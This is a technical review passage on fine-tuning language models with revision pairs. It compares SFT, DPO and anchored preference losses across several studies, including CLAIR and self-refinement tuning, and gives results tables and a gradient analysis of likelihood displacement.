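The researchers trained six models and had four annotators compare responses from these models and the untrained model on 40 new prompts. They converted the annotators' 263 judgements into Elo ratings, a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. A judge based on GPT-4 made another 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts.

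| Training data | Examples or pairs | Elo, human judges | Difference from the best model, 95% interval | Elo, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1383 | −305 to −71 | 1355 |
| Final revisions (SFT) | 277 | 1377 | −310 to −70 | 1353 |
| Ordinary comparisons | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 | 1376 |
| First edit against original | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 | 1435 |
| Final revision against original | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 | 1617 |
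| Single edits, random subset | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 | 1602 |
| All single edits | 1,303 | 1634 | Best model | 1629 |

A 169-point lead over the model trained on ordinary comparisons means winning against it about 73% of the time. However, the interval is wide, from 4 to 247 points, because each of the 21 pairings among the seven models received only about 13 human judgements. The human results also don't show a clear difference between the four kinds of revision pair. With GPT-4 as the judge, the lead over ordinary comparisons was clearer, at 207 to 291 points.

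Cutting the single edits to 277 lowered the rating by only 14 points, so having more pairs doesn't explain the result. Training only on first edits did worse, especially according to GPT-4. Those pairs always correct the earliest disliked passage, so they probably cover a narrower range of faults.

In the comparison with ordinary rankings, the starting model and the loss differed as well as the feedback. The models trained on revision pairs had already gone through SFT on the final revisions, while the model trained on ordinary comparisons started from Llama without this SFT. CH-Wang and colleagues chose the best of four losses for each kind of data on a validation set, and so used DPO for ordinary comparisons and APO-down for every kind of revision pair.

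### Why imitating the revisions changed so little

SFT on the 277 final revisions left the rating almost unchanged, but then training on the contrast between the same revisions and the originals raised it by 235 points. The revisions must therefore have contained useful information that the model did not learn from SFT, and the choice of loss mattered at least as much as the feedback in this experiment.

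One likely reason is that most of a revised response is text the model had already written. Suppose 1,000 unchanged tokens have an average probability of 0.9 and two corrected tokens each have a probability of 0.05. The SFT push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability, so the pushes add up to about 100 for the unchanged tokens and 1.9 for the corrected ones. The pushes on unchanged tokens partly cancel because they point in different directions, but with few examples they can still outweigh the corrections. A contrastive loss removes most of the pushes on unchanged tokens, since those tokens appear in both the original and the revised response.

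Another way to remove them is to keep imitation but apply the loss only to the corrected words. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen3-32B to obey rules about how it writes its reasoning, such as using only capital letters or avoiding commas. An editor, partly a program and partly GPT-5, found the first violation and replaced it with a minimal correction. The model then continued from the corrected text, and the process repeated until the reasoning complied. The average correction was less than two tokens long.

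The untrained model followed 13% of the instructions. This rose to 40.3% after SFT on the complete corrected texts, and to 87% after training on only the corrected tokens of the same texts. Collecting new corrections as the model changed raised it further, to 97%. The corrected-token method also penalised drift from the original model on the unedited text, but it still beat SFT when this penalty was removed. The rules are easy to check and have little to do with human preferences. Yakovleva and colleagues also did not test DPO on their edits.

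Imitation can work well when a model can't yet do the task. In *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on machine translations that people had corrected, with 7,000 examples for German and 9,290 for Russian. The scores below come from XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality.

| Training | English to German | English to Russian |
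|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| SFT on the corrected translations | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Contrastive loss only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| SFT, then contrastive loss | 97.5 | 94.4 |

Before training, the model used by Berger and colleagues often translated the instruction into Russian and ignored the source text. SFT fixed most of this, but the contrastive loss alone did not. A contrastive loss changes how likely two translations are relative to each other, so both can remain very unlikely. Berger and colleagues got the best results by first making good translations likely and then training the model to avoid the errors in the original translations.

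SFT did not improve Llama's responses by itself, but it may have made the contrastive training that followed more effective. CH-Wang and colleagues report no revision-pair run without SFT, so SFT's contribution to the result for marked passages is unknown.

### Losses for nearly identical responses

When CH-Wang and colleagues used DPO on revision pairs from single edits, the model's output could degenerate completely. They mention that DPO can fail on such similar pairs through likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less likely during training, but they did not establish the cause in their own runs.

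Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show how similarity can produce this effect. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and other responses. One small DPO step changes those log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

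where $C$ is positive. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ measures how much a change that raises one response also raises the other. Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 10$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 14$. With an inner product of 8, the preferred response rises by $2C$ and the other falls by $6C$. With an inner product of 11, the preferred response falls by $C$ and the other by $3C$. The margin grows in both cases.

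Yuan and colleagues show in simplified models and confirm in experiments that the inner product grows as two responses share more tokens. Summary A and its revision share nearly all their tokens. Shared wording isn't a reliable warning sign, though. Razin and colleagues found that edit distance didn't predict how far the preferred response's probability would fall.

A further problem is that, in a chain of edits, each intermediate version is preferred in one pair and rejected in the next. A half-edited response may also be worse than the original because its style or aims have become inconsistent. CH-Wang and colleagues also point out that standard losses treat a preference as the result of a noisy choice between two responses. A revision involves no such choice, so it gives no estimate of how much better the new version is.

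Two kinds of loss control what happens to the preferred response. DPO-Positive works like DPO as long as the preferred response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and adds a penalty when it becomes less likely. Anchored preference optimization (APO) comes from D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. With $r = \beta u$, where $u$ is the log-ratio used in DPO, its two main versions are

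$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. APO-down lowers both likelihoods, but lowers that of the other response more. The table compares the losses at $\beta = 0.1$ for two outcomes with the same margin.

| Loss | Preferred response rises (log-ratios +2 and −8) | Both responses fall (log-ratios −2 and −12) |
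|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| DPO-Positive | 0.313 | More than 0.313 |
| APO-zero | −0.240 | −0.219 |
| APO-down | −0.181 | −0.281 |

Lowering the probability of the preferred response makes sense if the model already writes better ones, because then only the difference between the two responses in a pair is worth learning, as with the weak pairs of Geng and colleagues. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore recommend APO-down in this case, and APO-zero when the model's responses are worse than the preferred ones.

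The experiment with marked passages doesn't fit this rule well. The revisions were meant to improve on the model's own responses, so the rule favors APO-zero, but APO-down did best on the validation set. One untested explanation is that the earlier round of SFT had already trained the model to write the revisions, which may have reduced the need to raise their probability further.

### Revisions from a stronger model

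D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also tested how the choice of loss interacts with the choice of pairs. In their method, Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR), Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes a response and GPT-4 Turbo revises it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the preferred response in the pair. They compared the resulting dataset with three others built from the same 32,000 prompts. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo chose the better of two Llama responses. The second used existing comparisons of responses from other models, and about 80% of the preferred responses came from models weaker than Llama. In the third, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new response from scratch, which was always treated as better than Llama's.

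The table shows the change in Llama's score on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45 on the June 2024 version and 40.5 on the August version. Each cell gives the June result followed by the August one.

| Preferred response | SFT | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision (CLAIR) | +0.65, +2.70 | +0.55, +5.05 | +7.65, +5.95 | −1.05, −1.20 |
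| Better of two Llama responses | +0.65, +4.20 | +4.00, +5.20 | +4.65, +5.35 | +3.65, +4.25 |
| Better response from other models | −1.95, +2.85 | +1.10, +4.30 | +0.80, +4.65 | +2.70, +4.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's new response | +2.45, +5.05 | −5.00, −3.10 | −1.70, −4.85 | −6.50, +1.65 |

Revisions gave the largest gains, but only with APO-zero. With DPO, comparisons of Llama's own responses did better on both versions, though the difference on the August version was tiny. A developer who tested only DPO would have concluded that these comparisons were at least as good as revisions. With responses from other, mostly weaker models, APO-down did best, as the rule predicts.

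The last row shows why the two responses in a pair should differ mainly in quality. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred response in both the first and last rows, but its new responses worked better than its revisions for SFT and much worse for DPO and APO-zero. A response written from scratch differs from Llama's in many ways unrelated to quality, and a contrastive loss trains on all of them.

The exact gains are less certain than the pattern. Each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training, chosen by its score on the same benchmark, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 and 4.39 points. The June figures for SFT in the first two rows are identical in the published results, including the averages and standard deviations, so one set may be a copying error. On the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, comparisons of Llama's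 own responses gained the most, at 7.63 points against 5.08 for CLAIR.

GPT-4 Turbo was asked for minimal revisions, but its edits were not very small either. On average, 43% of the distinct tokens in a CLAIR pair appeared in both responses, compared with 39% for two separate responses from Llama.

### Models that make their own revision pairs

A model that can criticise and revise its own responses can produce ranked pairs without an annotator. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) call their version self-refinement tuning in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*. In the first stage, GPT-4 Turbo criticised and revised about 22,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model. The researchers then used SFT to train models of three sizes to write a response, a critique and a revision in sequence. In the second stage, each model did this on new prompts and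 scored both its original response and its revision. Pairs in which the revision scored higher became training data for DPO.

The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, had a win rate of 9.6% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 before training, 20.2% after the first stage and 25.8% after the second. The same model trained by DPO on ordinary comparisons reached 16.5%. The self-refining model had an advantage in this test, because the judge saw its revised response, while the DPO model had only one attempt. The self-refining model's responses also became about 70% longer. At 13 billion parameters, though, the second stage raised the win rate from 12.6% to 15.9% while responses became slightly shorter, so length doesn't explain that gain.

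A model's size limited how much it could improve by teaching itself. Across four benchmarks, the second stage raised the two larger models' average scores but lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's from 54.4 to 53.4.

Hu and colleagues also measured what the critiques added in the first stage. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3.5 78.9% of the time before training, 84.2% after training on revisions alone and 88.7% after training on the full sequence. When they removed the critique but kept the first response and the revision, the win rate was 83.6%, so the critiques accounted for about 5 points. Removing just the numerical score from the critique lowered the win rate by 1.1 points, while removing the list of weaknesses lowered it by 3.2.

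### Rewards for individual words

Revision pairs can also be used to train a reward model to identify which words account for a preference. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, had Claude 2 make minimal edits to the less preferred responses in an existing comparison dataset. Their reward model scores every token, and a response's reward is the average of its token scores. If the original and edited responses have the same length and the unchanged tokens keep the same scores, those tokens cancel out. For summary A and its revision, only the difference between the scores of "3" and "13" would remain.

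They used PPO to train LLaMA-7B against this reward, so the method isn't supervised, but the experiment separates the effect of the edited data from that of token-level scoring. The model's win rate against DaVinci003 was 46.5% with ordinary comparisons, 51.2% with edited pairs and one score per response, and 51.6% with edited pairs and a score per token (each ±1.8 points). Nearly all the gain came with the edited data. Claude both edited the responses and judged the results, which may have favoured models trained on its edits.

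DPO can also weight words differently without a reward model. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each token of the rejected response a weight between 0 and 1, and lowers the weight where penalising the token would interfere with preferred behaviour. In summary A, this should let training penalise "13" fully without penalising correct words such as "library".

### Comparisons that come with reasons

The methods so far turn a critique into a ranked pair. A developer can also start with a comparison and ask the annotator to explain it, for example, "B is better because its date is right." Just, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed adding such rationales to the data used for direct preference training. A developer could, for example, train on the ranked pair with DPO and add a critique-prediction loss on the explanation.

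The annotators in the marked-passage experiment also briefly explained each comparison. CH-Wang and colleagues trained the comparison model only on the choices, so they did not test whether including the explanations would have closed the gap between ordinary comparisons and revision pairs.

Explanations can also help produce the ranking. A generative reward model writes its reasoning before scoring a response, while a conventional one gives only a score. The models in self-refinement tuning also reason first, ending each critique with a score. On 500 human comparisons, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the preferred response a higher score 74.4% of the time after the first stage, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 Turbo. Training a small model to write better responses can evidently make it a worse judge, since this model's accuracy fell to 68.2% after DPO. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy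 barely changed, going from 72.8% to 72.3%.

Tayal and colleagues, drawing on work from 2025 and 2026, describe reward models that reason before scoring each step of a solution. They conclude that these models keep more of the information in a verbal judgement than models that give only a score. They also report that models trained to write critiques do better than general models that criticise their own output, and that training the critic and the responding model together helps further. They give no figures for how much written reasoning improves the model trained on the scores.

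### What developers have published

Meta used human revisions in developing Llama 3.1, according to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who think the aim was to increase the difference in quality, not to keep the edits small. An annotator can add a revision to an ordinary comparison by editing the winner. If the annotator prefers summary B to summary A and then adds the reopening to B, the edited B ranks first, the original B second and A third. The two versions of B differ only in whether they mention the reopening, while the other pairs differ in several ways.

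As with the marked passages, SFT on human revisions was not enough for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* editing model, which also needed a reward model and reinforcement learning. However, this model was learning to edit responses rather than write them.

*Olmo 3* and Instella-MoE instead used DPO pairs with one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, which need neither a critique nor a refiner. Only the developers have reported the gains for *HelpSteer3*, *Olmo 3* and Instella-MoE, and none of these results compares revision pairs with ordinary comparisons under otherwise identical training.
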